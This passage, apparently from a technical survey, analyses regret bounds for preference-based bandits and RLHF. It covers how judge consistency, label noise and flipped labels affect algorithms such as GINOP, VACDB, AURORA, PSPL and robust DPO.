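SE-POPO comes first each time, but it leads XPO by well under one percentage point under the training judge. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger, but that benchmark uses a different judge, and Chen and colleagues warn that such benchmarks reveal little about how well the algorithm works. They also dropped half of the exploration bonus because generating fresh responses to compute it was too slow. They prove that the guarantee on preference regret still holds without that half, up to a change in the penalty term, but suspect that the reduced bonus encourages longer responses.

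A smaller experiment tests the explanation more directly. It uses iterative DPO to compare training in which the current policy writes both responses with training in which the initial model writes one of them. After the third round, the win rates against the initial model were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively, but the average rewards differed far more. The paper's table gives −2.63 for the policy that wrote both responses and −0.02 for the one trained against the initial model, but these two entries look swapped. According to the text, the policy trained against the initial model hardly improved in the third round, and the nearly identical DPO run in the main experiment ended at −0.02. With the entries exchanged, the policy that wrote both responses went from −3.35 to −0.02, while the other went only from −4.09 to −2.63. This fits the theory well, because the second policy had a much lower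 reward than the first but almost the same win rate against a weak opponent.

### From κ to 1/κ in logistic bandits

Another way to avoid the exponential factor is to stop assuming the worst-case slope for the link. The idea comes from *logistic bandits*, in which the agent picks one option per round and sees a success with probability σ(score) and a failure otherwise. A typical example is a website that shows one advertisement per visit and records whether the visitor clicks.

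The first bound for this problem, by Filippi and colleagues in 2010, grew like κ√T. As Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, recount, Faury and colleagues lowered the rate to d√(κT) in 2020, and Abeille and colleagues lowered it again in 2021 to

d√(T/κ*)

where κ* is one over the slope at the best option. A flat curve had been a cost in the earlier bounds, and in this one it is a benefit.

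The improvement relies on a property of the link called *self-concordance*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, define it as

|σ″(z)| ≤ R · σ′(z) for all z

for some constant R, which is 1 for success-or-failure rewards. We can check this for the logistic link, where σ″ = σ′ · (1 − 2σ) and the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. It follows that the slope changes by at most a factor of e for each unit of score. Once the agent knows a score to within one unit, it can divide by the slope near that score, give or take a factor of e, instead of by the flattest slope anywhere. Thurstone's normal curve has no such constant, because its slope falls faster and faster in the tails.

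The case of a single unknown score shows where 1/κ* comes from. Let σ′ be the slope at that score. After n tries, the error in the score is about 1/√(nσ′), by the earlier Fisher information calculation. Regret in a logistic bandit is measured in lost successes, and an error in the score lowers the success probability by only σ′ times that error. The loss is therefore about σ′/√(nσ′) = √(σ′/n), and adding this up over T rounds gives √(σ′T), or √(T/κ*). A flatter slope therefore lowers regret, because it reduces the loss from each error by more than it increases the error.

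Regret measured in score doesn't get this reduction. The loss stays at 1/√(nσ′), and the total is √(κ*T). Duels measured in score don't get it either, but they have a different advantage, because near the end of learning both options are close to the best one, so the gap is close to zero and the slope σ′ is close to ¼.

| Feedback | What regret counts | Slope near the best choice | Growth of regret |
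|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of one option | Lost successes | 1/κ* | √(T/κ*) |
| Success or failure of one option | Lost score | 1/κ* | √(κ*T) |
| Duel between two options | Lost score | ¼ | 2√T |

If the best advertisement has a score of −5, it gets a click about once in 150 visits, and κ* is also about 150. The agent can't make the slope of the click probability steeper while it keeps showing that advertisement. In a duel, it can get a steeper slope by pairing the best option with one that is nearly as good.

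Liu and colleagues show that the cancellation in the first row is not an artifact of the analysis. Their hard case has d yes-or-no choices, all on the same flat part of the curve. Flatness limits what each round reveals, so after T rounds the agent can't settle choices whose combined effect on the score is less than about d√(κ*/T). The same flatness then divides the loss from wrong choices by κ*, which leaves a loss of d/√(κ*T) in success probability for the final recommendation. They also find that adding poor but informative options can make a problem much easier for an agent that is free to experiment, but an agent that has to keep its running regret low can't try those options often.

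### GINOP keeps κ out of the leading term

Ben Yahmed and colleagues carry this idea over to duels. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps a set of plausible score functions, namely all those that explain the past labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one, f̂. For any two options x and x′, let ω(x, x′) be the largest disagreement within this set about the gap between them. In each round GINOP duels the pair that maximizes

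f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′)

The first two terms favor options that look good, and ω favors pairs whose gap is uncertain. An option compared with itself has ω = 0, so the agent has little reason to play one option twice until it is fairly sure of that option. LPbRL, in contrast, uses only uncertainty to choose among the policies it has kept.

This rule guarantees that when the agent plays x and x′, the regret of that round is at most ω(x, x′). The agent could have played the best option, x*, against x, so f̂(x*) + ω(x*, x) is at most f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′). The true lead of x* over x is at most f̂(x*) − f̂(x) + ω(x*, x), and therefore at most f̂(x′) − f̂(x) + ω(x, x′). The same argument with x and x′ exchanged bounds the lead of x* over x′. When we average the two bounds, the estimates cancel and only ω(x, x′) remains.

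The proof then has to show that ω shrinks. For general score functions, the usual tool is the *eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of duels in which each one can still surprise an agent that has predicted all the earlier ones well. The standard version measures surprise by the squared error in the score, and Bakhtiari and colleagues proved in 2025 that it must then grow with κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a *locally sensitive* version. In theirs, a duel z counts as a surprise if some function q fits the earlier labels to within a small total loss ε² but

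σ′(q*(z)) · (q*(z) − q(z))² > ε²

where q* gives the true gaps. The slope in front discounts errors about lopsided duels, which the labels can hardly reveal. For scores that are linear in d features, this dimension is of order d times a logarithm, with no κ.

The discount has to be undone at the end, because regret is in units of score. Here the proof uses the fact that both options fall short of x*, so the gap between them is at most twice the round's regret. A round with low regret is therefore a nearly even duel with a slope near ¼, and a round with a flat slope must have high regret, which can't happen often. In the linear case the result is

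R(T) ≤ Õ( 2d√T + κd³ )

The first term matches a known lower bound of order d√T. κ appears only in the second term, which depends on T only through logarithmic factors. For scores described by a kernel, Kayal and colleagues had already removed κ from the leading term in 2025, using an algorithm that works in phases.

### Are duels really as good as rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues claim that preferences are as statistically efficient as observed rewards. This is true of the rate, since both kinds of feedback allow regret of order d√T with no exponential factor multiplying √T.

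Near the best option, a duel is as informative as two reward measurements, each with error variance 2, so it isn't necessarily as informative as observing a reward directly. More precise reward measurements lower regret in proportion to their typical error, but a better method of choosing duels can't raise the slope above ¼.

The second term also matters for a long time. With S = 5 and d = 3, κd³ is about 600,000, and the growing term 2d√T doesn't reach that size until about 10 billion duels. A bound of √(κd³T), like that of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, is lower than GINOP's for roughly the first 600,000 duels and much higher later on. (These figures are ours, and ignore constants and logarithms.) So the exponential factor has moved into the early phase of learning, which may account for almost all the regret of a short run. SE-POPO's theorem has no exponential term, but it covers only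 the policy produced at the end of training, not the regret along the way. Neither paper offers an algorithm with both d√T regret and an early term that is polynomial in S.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran each method for 2,000 rounds on 30 options and averaged the results over 20 runs. They tested linear scores with d = 10, the bumpy Ackley function, and a cosine function that the agent learned with a neural network. GINOP had lower regret than the rival methods, except on the Ackley function, where Kayal and colleagues' phased algorithm did about as well.

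We can learn something about the selection rule from these results, but little about the theorem. With d = 10, the term κd³ is at least 4,000, because κ is at least 4, while 2d√T is only about 900 after 2,000 rounds. The theorem's set of plausible functions is also very wide. It includes any function whose total log-loss exceeds that of the best fit by no more than about 60(2S + 1) times a logarithm, a margin of more than 3,100 for S = 1 and T = 2,000. A function that gives every option the same score has a total log-loss of only 2,000 × ln 2 ≈ 1,390, so with the printed constants the agent couldn't rule out that all the options are equally good.

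### Logarithmic regret for a different goal

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that their algorithm's regret grows only like log T, which looks far better than √T. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training language models on human preferences.) The algorithm is also simpler, with no bonus and no confidence set. In each round it fits scores to the labels, samples one response from the policy that is best for those scores, and duels it with a response from the reference policy π₀.

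What makes this possible is the goal. Wu and colleagues maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

E[s] − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how different the two policies' choices are, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy for this objective picks each response with probability proportional to π₀ · e^(ηs). When scores lie between 0 and 1, this probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference's. The agent therefore keeps trying every response that the reference would try, so it explores even though the objective doesn't reward exploration.

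The penalty also makes small errors cheap. The penalized objective is smooth around its maximum, so an error in the scores costs an amount proportional to its square. The squared error after n duels is about 1/n, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T is about ln T. Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to the error itself, and the sum of 1/√n gives √T. The full bound is of order

e^η · d · log(|𝓡|T/δ)

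where d is again an eluder dimension. In simulations with six options and η = 1, the greedy agent's regret was similar to that of agents with an exploration bonus, though slightly higher as the rounds went on.

This regret measures the distance to the best *penalized* policy, which scores lower than the best possible policy. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, the reference picks each half the time, and η = 1. The best penalized policy picks the better response only 73% of the time. An agent that plays this policy from the start has no penalized regret, but in every round it scores 0.27 points less on average than an agent that always picks the better response.

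Raising η reduces this loss but increases the bound. With two equally likely responses, the loss can be as large as 0.28/η per round, depending on the gap between them. To keep it below 0.01 whatever the gap, η must be about 28, and e^28 is over a trillion (our calculation). Chen and colleagues' warning about weak opponents doesn't apply here, even though the opponent is always the reference, because Wu and colleagues assume that gaps never exceed 1. With a larger range of scores, the ratio between the policies would grow from e^η to e^(η·R_max), and the link would also flatten.

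### What chance does to trajectories

SE-POPO, GINOP and the greedy algorithm all rely on the agent choosing exactly what the judge compares. This is reasonable for a language model, which can in principle produce any response, but the tea robot chooses only a route. An agent using GINOP's rule on routes would also have to search through pairs of policies, as LPbRL does, but the statistical obstacle is more serious.

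SE-POPO's lemma assumes that y* is at least as good as any other response to the same prompt. The lemma therefore fails in a stochastic environment, where even the best policy can produce bad trajectories. In the earlier example of A and B, the better policy loses most of its duels, so low preference regret doesn't guarantee low score regret.

GINOP's argument fails because two runs of the best policy can have very different scores. If one run spills and the other doesn't, the duel between them has a large score gap however well the agent has learned. Duels between runs with the same outcome have a small gap, but they give the agent no information about how much a spill matters.

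Our own example suggests that the exponential factor can't always be avoided. A safe policy always scores 0. A risky policy scores 1 nine times in ten and −L otherwise. The agent knows the odds but not L. The risky policy is better on average exactly when L is below 9, so the agent has to learn L well enough to distinguish, say, L = 8 from L = 10.

The agent can learn this only from how often the judge prefers a disaster to something better. If L = 8, a disaster beats a safe run about once in 3,000 duels, and only one risky run in ten is a disaster, so the first such upset takes about 30,000 rounds on average. Until then, the labels look much the same in both cases, and whichever policies the agent plays, it loses 0.05 points per round on average over the two cases. Halving the probability of disaster moves the break-even point to L = 19. To tell L = 18 from L = 20, the agent would wait about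 1.3 billion rounds for the first upset.

The extra regret also continues past the early phase. Suppose L is either slightly above or slightly below 9. Each round carries at most about 0.1·e^(−9) units of Fisher information about L, so after T rounds the agent can't resolve differences smaller than about √(e⁹/(0.1·T)). Choosing the wrong policy adds a tenth of that difference to the regret each round, so the regret over T rounds is of order √(0.1·e⁹·T), or about 28√T. For the rarer disaster it is about 3,000√T. The leading term therefore grows nearly in proportion to √κ, and the √κ in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee for trajectories in general.

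The example is deliberately hard because no trajectory scores between a safe run and a disaster. If the agent could also produce runs that score −3 and −6, it could estimate how bad the disaster is through a series of smaller comparisons, with far fewer duels. Deterministic environments also avoid the exponential factor, since the agent only needs to know which trajectory is best. The factor comes from having to weigh a rare, very bad outcome against a common, mildly good one, using a judge who almost always prefers the good one.

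## Does a more consistent judge mean lower regret?

We can't assume that a more consistent judge (a larger β) lowers regret, and the exponential growth of κ with β is a reason to doubt it. When an agent measures rewards directly, more precise measurements can't hurt, because the agent could always add random errors to make them as noisy as less precise ones. But randomly flipping a consistent judge's labels doesn't reproduce the labels of a careless judge. Flipping pulls every win rate towards one half by the same proportion, whereas a careless judge makes many more mistakes on close duels but still gets most lopsided ones right.

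### The leading term falls as 1/β

In a linear bandit, each reward is a weighted sum of an option's d features plus an error. If the error has standard deviation ν, the leading term of the regret over T rounds is of order νd√T, so halving ν halves the long-run regret. This is because the estimates are off by about ν/√n after n observations, and these errors add up to about 2ν√T for each feature direction.

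We can derive the counterpart for duels from the Fisher information. When P = σ(βΔ), a nearly even duel gives information β²/4 about the gap Δ, the same as one reading of the gap with standard deviation 2/β. Replacing ν with 2/β gives a leading term of order 2d√T/β, so doubling the judge's consistency β should also halve the long-run regret.

This is our own calculation, but we can check it against the bound Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove for GINOP, 2d√T + κd³. They set β to 1, so we treat βs as the score, apply their bound, and divide by β to return to the original units. The leading term becomes 2d√T/β, which agrees with our calculation. The same conversion applies to the lower bound of order d√T, so no algorithm can improve on the 1/β scaling in the long run.

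The proof gives less than this because GINOP's confidence radius contains a factor 2S + 1, which the Õ notation hides. The conversion replaces S with βS, so this factor becomes 2βS + 1, and its square root appears in the regret bound. With S = 2, raising β from 1 to 4 therefore cuts the proven leading term by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4. The early term also becomes κd³/β, where κ is now about e^(2βS).

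Bounds with κ in the leading term behave very differently. The table applies the same conversion to the tea robot, whose largest score gap is 4. The last three columns show the factor that multiplies √T, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

| β | κ | GINOP, 2/β | Bounds with √κ, √κ/β | Bounds with κ, κ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 8 | 9.0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 4 | 6.2 | 19 |
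| 1 | 57 | 2 | 7.5 | 57 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1 | 27 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 0.5 | 745 | 2.2 million |

In the last two columns, the guarantee soon gets worse as the judge becomes more consistent. The bounds with κ are smallest when β times the largest gap is about 1.5. Those with √κ are smallest when it is about 2.4, which is also where the noise is most informative for measuring that gap. The SHd√T rate in Pacchiano and colleagues' abstract wouldn't change with β, because multiplying the scores by β increases S, and dividing the regret by β cancels that increase.

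If the agent chooses the compared options directly, the growth with β comes from the proofs. With a perfect judge and a fixed list of K options, a knockout tournament finds the best one in K − 1 duels. For trajectories, the growth can be real. Take the earlier example of a risky policy that scores 1 nine times in ten and −L otherwise, where the agent has to find out whether L is above or below 9. Repeating that calculation with β included, the unavoidable regret is of order √(0.1·e^(9β)·T)/β:

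- about 6√T at β = 0.5
- about 28√T at β = 1
- about 1,300√T at β = 2

A perfect judge never reveals the size of L, so the agent may lose the same amount every round forever. In this example, the best judge has a β of only about 0.27 and prefers a disaster to a safe run in one duel out of twelve.

### Bounds that adapt to the variance

A bound of νd√T uses one noise level for the whole run. Bandit researchers have replaced it with bounds that add up the actual variance of each round, so an agent benefits whenever some measurements happen to be precise. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, extended this idea to duels. The abstract gives the regret as

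Õ( d·√(Σσₜ²) + d )

where σₜ² is the variance of the label in round t, which is p(1 − p). The options can change from round to round.

Their algorithm, VACDB, works in layers. Each layer has its own data, its own fitted weights and a target uncertainty, which is ½ in layer 1, ¼ in layer 2 and so on. Every round starts in layer 1 with all the options, and proceeds as follows:

1. If the agent's uncertainty about some pair exceeds the target, it duels that pair and stores the label in this layer.
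2. If no pair exceeds the target, it drops the options whose estimated scores trail too far behind the best and takes the rest to the next layer.
3. Once its uncertainty about every remaining pair is below T^(−3/2), it duels the pair with the highest sum of estimated scores plus an uncertainty bonus (the rule that GINOP also uses), and doesn't store the label.

The agent weights each stored duel by the layer's target divided by its uncertainty about the pair, so no single duel has too much influence on the fit. The variance determines how far an option may trail before the agent drops it, but it doesn't affect these weights, despite the algorithm's name. The agent estimates the variance by adding up the squared errors of its own predictions, so predictable labels let it drop bad options sooner. In the lower layers, where the fit is still rough, the agent assumes the largest possible variance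 instead.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues restate the result as κd√(Σσₜ²) + κ²d, which agrees with the abstract, though it looks much worse. The theorem that Di and colleagues prove contains the same factors of κ, written in terms of the link's smallest slope, 1/κ. They assume that this slope is at least some positive constant, which the abstract treats as fixed and omits.

For the logistic link the omission matters a great deal, because the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p). If no slope is below 1/κ, no variance is either, and the sum of the variances is at least T/κ. The leading term is then at least

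κd·√(T/κ) = d√(κT)

So even when every duel is as lopsided as possible, low variance cancels only half of the exponent of κ. GINOP's leading term of 2d√T is never larger, because κ is at least 4.

Di and colleagues tested VACDB in a simulation with 5 features, 32 options and 4,000 rounds, averaged over 128 runs. After they tuned each algorithm's confidence radius, VACDB had lower average regret than three algorithms that ignore variance. They also multiplied the true weights by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which is the same as changing β, and VACDB's regret fell as the factor grew.

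It isn't clear that the variance estimate produced these gains. With the printed constants, the agent starts using the estimate in layer 8 at the earliest, but four layers were enough to eliminate every suboptimal option in this experiment. Unless the tuned version used a lower threshold, VACDB did better for other reasons, such as its layers or its rule for picking pairs. The test with rescaled weights doesn't show that the estimate helped either, since the 1/β calculation predicts that algorithms that ignore variance would also have lower regret in the original units.

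### Near the best option, every duel is a coin flip

With direct rewards, the best option may also have the most predictable reward, so the variances can stay small while the agent does well. This can't happen in duels, where the variance rises towards ¼ as both options approach the best one.

A label's variance can be below ⅛ only if β times the gap between the two options is at least 1.76. One of the options then falls short of the best by at least 1.76/β, so the round adds at least 0.88/β to the regret. An agent with total regret R can have at most βR/0.88 such rounds, and every other round adds at least ⅛ to the sum of variances. If regret grows more slowly than T, the sum must grow in proportion to T, and a variance-aware bound grows like √T again.

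The variance is also a poor measure of how consistent the judge is. A duel between two equally good options has variance ¼ whether β is 1 or 100. Near the optimum, a consistent judge's labels are more informative because the win rate changes faster with the gap, and the variance doesn't show this.

Trajectories are an exception, since comparing a run without a spill to a run with one gives a low-variance label no matter how well the robot has learned. But that low variance doesn't help the robot learn how bad a spill is, as the disaster example shows.

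An agent that has found the best option and plays it against itself for T rounds adds T/4 to the sum of variances but nothing to its regret. The proof for VACDB needs only the variances of the exploratory duels, which are always between different options. The bound could therefore be much smaller than stated if the agent explores in only a few rounds.

Di and colleagues also say that their algorithm has regret of only Õ(d) when comparisons are deterministic, because the variances are then zero. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which assumes that the link is differentiable with a slope above a positive constant. A deterministic judge's link violates this assumption because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero and is flat everywhere else. If we approach the deterministic case by raising β, both κ and the bound grow without limit.

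The comparison with noiseless rewards is also misleading, because a noiseless reward is an exact number, so d suitable readings determine d weights, while a noiseless label is still one bit. One bit at a time is enough in favourable cases. For example, when the robot halves the range of possible waiting times with each answer, its errors also halve each time and add up to a constant. This argument requires the agent to have suitable options to compare, and it doesn't involve the variance of the labels.

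*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) replaces the linear scores with a neural network. Its regret bound contains d√(Σσ̂ₜ²), with estimated variances, plus a separate √(dT). The second term appears because the algorithm uses a minimum variance of about 1/d, so the bound would still grow like √T even if every label were perfectly predictable. Another term, proportional to T²/m^(1/6), accounts for the error of approximating the scores with a network of width m. Keeping this term below √T over 1,000 rounds would require a width of about 10²⁷, ignoring the term's other factors.

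### When the agent can stop asking

Regret can grow much more slowly than √T if the best option is clearly better than the rest. Suppose every other option falls short of it by at least Δ, which researchers call a *gap* or *margin* condition. To tell two options apart with error probability around 1/T, the agent needs about 8·log T/(β²Δ²) duels while βΔ is small. Each duel costs Δ/2, so the total regret is about

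4·log T/(β²Δ)

per competing option. Here β is squared, because a more consistent judge reduces the number of duels needed instead of the loss from each small error. With a margin, doubling β cuts the regret to a quarter (again by our own calculation).

The agent also needs fewer labels, since it can stop asking for comparisons once it knows which action is best. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, AURORA, based on this idea. In each round the agent sees a new situation and lists the actions that are best under at least one preference function consistent with the labels so far. If the list contains one action, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise it picks two actions from the list and asks for a comparison. It picks at random at first, then switches to a rule that favours actions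 with good estimates if its accumulated uncertainty gets too large.

Up to logarithmic factors, AURORA's regret is at most the smaller of √T and d/Δ, and it makes at most d²/Δ² queries, where d is the eluder dimension. With d = 3 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 900 queries however long the agent runs, ignoring constants. The agent doesn't need to know Δ in advance. If we multiply the scores by β and then convert the regret back to the original scale, the d/Δ bound becomes d/(β²Δ). This agrees with the calculation above as long as the rescaled gaps stay between −1 and 1, as Sekhari and colleagues assume.

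The margin has to hold in every situation, which is a strong requirement for whole policies. Two policies that differ only in a state reached once in a thousand runs have nearly the same average score, so Δ is tiny and d/Δ is too large to be useful. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this in their version for multi-step tasks by letting the learner ask an expert at each step which of two actions is better in the current state. The margin between those actions doesn't depend on how rarely the learner reaches that state.

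In their model, the expert compares actions by the rewards that would follow each one if the expert then took over. A learner trained this way can outperform the expert. But the expert has to judge an action's consequences without seeing them, and the model of Knox and colleagues requires the same kind of expertise. When the judge compares whole runs, collecting the comparisons in batches, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do, can also reduce the number of labels needed.

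### A consistent judge with the wrong weights

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater's competence with two numbers. One is β. The other, λ, measures how well the rater knows the true weights θ. The rater uses weights ϑ that differ from θ by a normal error with standard deviation 1/λ in each direction, and prefers the first trajectory with probability

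σ( β·⟨φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁), ϑ⟩ )

Errors caused by a low β average out over many labels, but errors caused by a low λ don't, because the rater uses the same ϑ every time. Suppose λ = 2 for the tea robot, so each weight is typically off by 0.5. The rater then typically misjudges the long route's true lead of 0.5 by about 0.52. By our calculation, about one in six such raters would teach the robot to take the short route, even with unlimited labels, and raising β would only make the robot learn that mistake sooner.

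Their algorithm, PSPL, starts with N comparisons that the rater has already made. It turns them into a probability distribution over rewards and dynamics, then collects K new comparisons, choosing policies by random sampling much as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. The aim is a good final policy, so Agnihotri and colleagues bound *simple regret*, the average shortfall of the policy chosen at the end. Up to logarithms, the bound is

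√( δ₂ · |S|²|A|H³ / K )

The rater's competence affects the bound only through δ₂, an upper limit on the probability that a policy estimated from the old comparisons alone is not optimal. δ₂ depends on N, the number of old comparisons, and γ, an upper limit on the rater's error rate. When N is 100, δ₂ multiplies the bound by about 0.0001 if γ is 0.1, 0.2 if γ is 0.5, and almost 1 if γ is 0.9.

The formula for γ has a sign error, however. As printed, it gives a *lower* error rate to a rater who knows less about the weights. The line before it in the proof leads instead to

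γ = exp( β·( B·√(2·ln(2√d·N))/λ − Δ_min ) ) + 1/N

where Δ_min is the smallest score gap in the old comparisons. With the sign corrected, a larger β helps only if λ is large enough for the bracket to be negative. Otherwise consistency makes the limit worse, which fits the idea of a rater who confidently repeats the same mistake. For the tea robot with N = 1,000, λ would have to be above about 16. And since γ depends on the smallest gap, a single pair of nearly equal trajectories can make it useless.

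The bound also doesn't show how noise affects the new labels. It shrinks as 1/√K even for a rater whose choices are almost random, although such labels contain almost no information about the reward. This happens because the proof bounds the agent's prediction error by its error about the dynamics and omits its error about the reward. If the agent already knew the dynamics, that step would imply zero prediction error, no matter how little the agent knew about the reward.

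The experiments support the idea that competence matters. In RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small standard test problems, PSPL's simple regret fell as λ, β or N increased, over five runs per setting. PSPL also did better than LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling, but part of its advantage over LPbRL comes from having more data, because LPbRL had no access to the old comparisons in this test.

### Assuming the wrong β

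PSPL needs λ and β as inputs. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating β by maximum likelihood, or from how evenly the old data spread over the available actions, reasoning that a careless rater's choices look more uniform. The second method includes a constant that someone has to choose, so it doesn't determine β's scale. They consider λ practically impossible to estimate, because one environment provides only one draw of the rater's mistaken weights.

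In the PSPL experiments, assuming the wrong β or λ made PSPL perform worse, but it still did better than the other algorithms. A wrong β should do limited harm because an agent that assumes β′ instead of β estimates every gap Δ as βΔ/β′, and scaling all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The factor matters when the agent combines the scores with something on a fixed scale:

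- **Stopping rules.** An agent that assumes twice the true β sees every gap at half its size. If it stops when its policy seems to be within 0.1 of the best, the true shortfall could be 0.2.
- **Prior beliefs.** PSPL begins with a normal distribution over the weights, and a wrong β makes the labels disagree with it about how large the weights are.
- **Confidence sets.** LPbRL and VACDB need κ or a limit on the slope as an input. If the tea robot assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it uses κ = 57 instead of about 3,000 and loses its guarantee. Assuming too large a β preserves the guarantee but makes the agent explore for far longer than it needs to.

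Mixing judges is more harmful because no single β is right. Suppose half the tea robot's labels come from a judge with β = 2 and half from one with β = 0.1. A dry run across the rug beats the long route in 62% of duels, and the long route beats a spill in 79%. An agent that fits one logistic curve to these two win rates estimates the gaps as 0.50 and 1.34, when the true gaps are 0.5 and 3.5. The careless judge hardly affects the estimate for the close comparison but greatly shrinks the estimate for the lopsided one, so spills look less bad than they are. The robot then rates the short route 0.04 above the long one and chooses it, however many labels it collects. PSPL can avoid this by fitting a separate λ and β for each rater, if it knows which rater gave each label.

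## What happens to regret when labels are wrong in ways the model does not allow?

Under the Bernoulli duel model, even a careless judge makes fewer mistakes as the score gap grows. But people also press the wrong key, look away at the wrong moment or misread the instructions, and these mistakes can happen however large the gap is. Random mistakes of this kind mostly slow learning down, but collecting more labels doesn't average out mistakes that are all in the same direction.

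### Random flips

Suppose the judge chooses as the model describes, and a slip then reverses the label with probability ε, the *flip rate*. If the judge prefers the first trajectory with probability p, the agent sees it win with probability

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p

At ε = 0.1, all observed win rates therefore lie between 10% and 90%.

The Fisher information in a label is the squared slope of the win rate divided by the variance of the label. For two nearly equal trajectories, flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and leave the variance at about ¼, so they multiply the information by (1 − 2ε)². The agent then needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision, or makes an error 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large with the same number of labels. That means 1.56 times the labels or 1.25 times the error at ε = 0.1, and 6.25 times the labels or 2.5 times the error at ε = 0.3.

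The same factors appear in regret bounds. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) studies contests in which the agent enters several options at once and learns only which one won. Its algorithm fills all the places with copies of just two options, so part of each contest is between copies of the same option. This dilutes the result exactly as flips would. With four places, the effect is the same as a flip rate ε of 1/6. The paper's √T bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.5 in this case. When the best option has a clear margin, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.25. The algorithm doesn't have to correct for the dilution, because flips never move a win rate across one half.

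Flipped labels do much more harm in lopsided duels. The table gives our own calculations for ε = 0.1. The third column shows the gap that an agent would estimate from unlimited labels if it ignored the flips. The last two columns show how many duels an agent needs to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 if it knows ε and corrects for the flips.

| True gap | Observed win rate | Estimate ignoring flips | Duels without flips | Duels with flips |
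|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 510 | 870 |
| 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 950 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 | 15,000 | 330,000 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 2.2 million | 6.8 billion |

When no labels are flipped, the slope and the variance of the label fall together as the gap grows, which is why some regret bounds contain √κ instead of κ. Flips keep the variance from falling below ε(1 − ε), so the information shrinks with the square of the slope, and the error in estimating a large gap is proportional to κ.

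### What happens if the agent ignores the flips?

The estimates in the table are in the right order, so the agent can still identify the better of two trajectories. But the estimate is 2.1 for a true gap of 5 and 0.78 for a true gap of 1. Flips shrink large gaps much more than small ones, and no estimate can exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Ignoring flipped labels can reverse the ranking of policies. In the earlier example, policy A scores 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, while policy B always scores 0. A is better by 1.2 on average. An agent that ignores a flip rate of 10% estimates A's average as 0.2 × 2.20 − 0.8 × 0.78 ≈ −0.18 and chooses B, however many labels it collects. In this example, a flip rate of 2.2% is enough to cause the mistake. The tea robot still ranks its routes correctly, although it puts the short route 0.19 below the long one instead of 0.5.

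### A floor under the judge's mistakes

Christiano and colleagues built a correction for this into their reward model in 2017. They assumed that the judge answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, because a person's chance of a slip does not fall to zero when one clip is far better than the other. The predicted win rate is then

0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.1 · ½ = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(Δ)

which is the formula for a flip rate of 5%, since half of the random answers agree with the judge's real preference anyway.

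The floor changes how much a surprising label affects the fit. Suppose the agent estimates a gap of 10, and the worse clip wins. Under the plain logistic model this should happen once in 22,000 duels, so the label pulls the estimate down as hard as any label can. With the floor, an upset has a probability of 5% anyway, and the pull is more than a thousand times weaker. A few slips can't ruin the fit. (These figures and the ones below are ours.)

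This protection leaves the agent with less information about large gaps. Under the plain model, about 450 duels are enough to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, because at least one upset among them is likely if the gap is 5 and very unlikely if it is 10. With a 5% floor, the win rates are 94.4% and 95.0%, and it takes about 19,000 duels to tell them apart as reliably.

The floor also makes rare disasters harder to learn about. In the earlier example of a risky policy with a rare disaster of unknown size, the unavoidable regret was about 28√T. If 5% of labels flip, it rises to about 620√T, even though the agent knows the flip rate.

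If the flip rate is unknown, a win rate of 95% could mean a reward gap of 2.9 with no flipped labels, or a very large gap with 5% of labels flipped. Duels between trajectories with an obvious winner would distinguish these cases, because almost all the wins by the worse trajectory must come from flipped labels.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the labels. Write x for the estimated gap between the reported winner and the reported loser. The ordinary loss for one label is ℓ(x) = −log σ(x). If a slip reversed the label, the agent should have used ℓ(−x) instead, but it can't tell which labels these are. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use

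[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(x) − ε · ℓ(−x) ] / (1 − 2ε)

for every label. If x is the gap in the direction of the judge's real choice, a correct label contributes this expression with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped one contributes the same expression with x and −x exchanged with probability ε. The ℓ(−x) terms cancel in the average and ℓ(x) remains. On average, then, the loss on flipped data equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

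For the logistic link, ℓ(−x) = ℓ(x) + x, so the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(x) − εx/(1 − 2ε). The correction pushes the estimate towards every reported winner by the same extra amount. This push is in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

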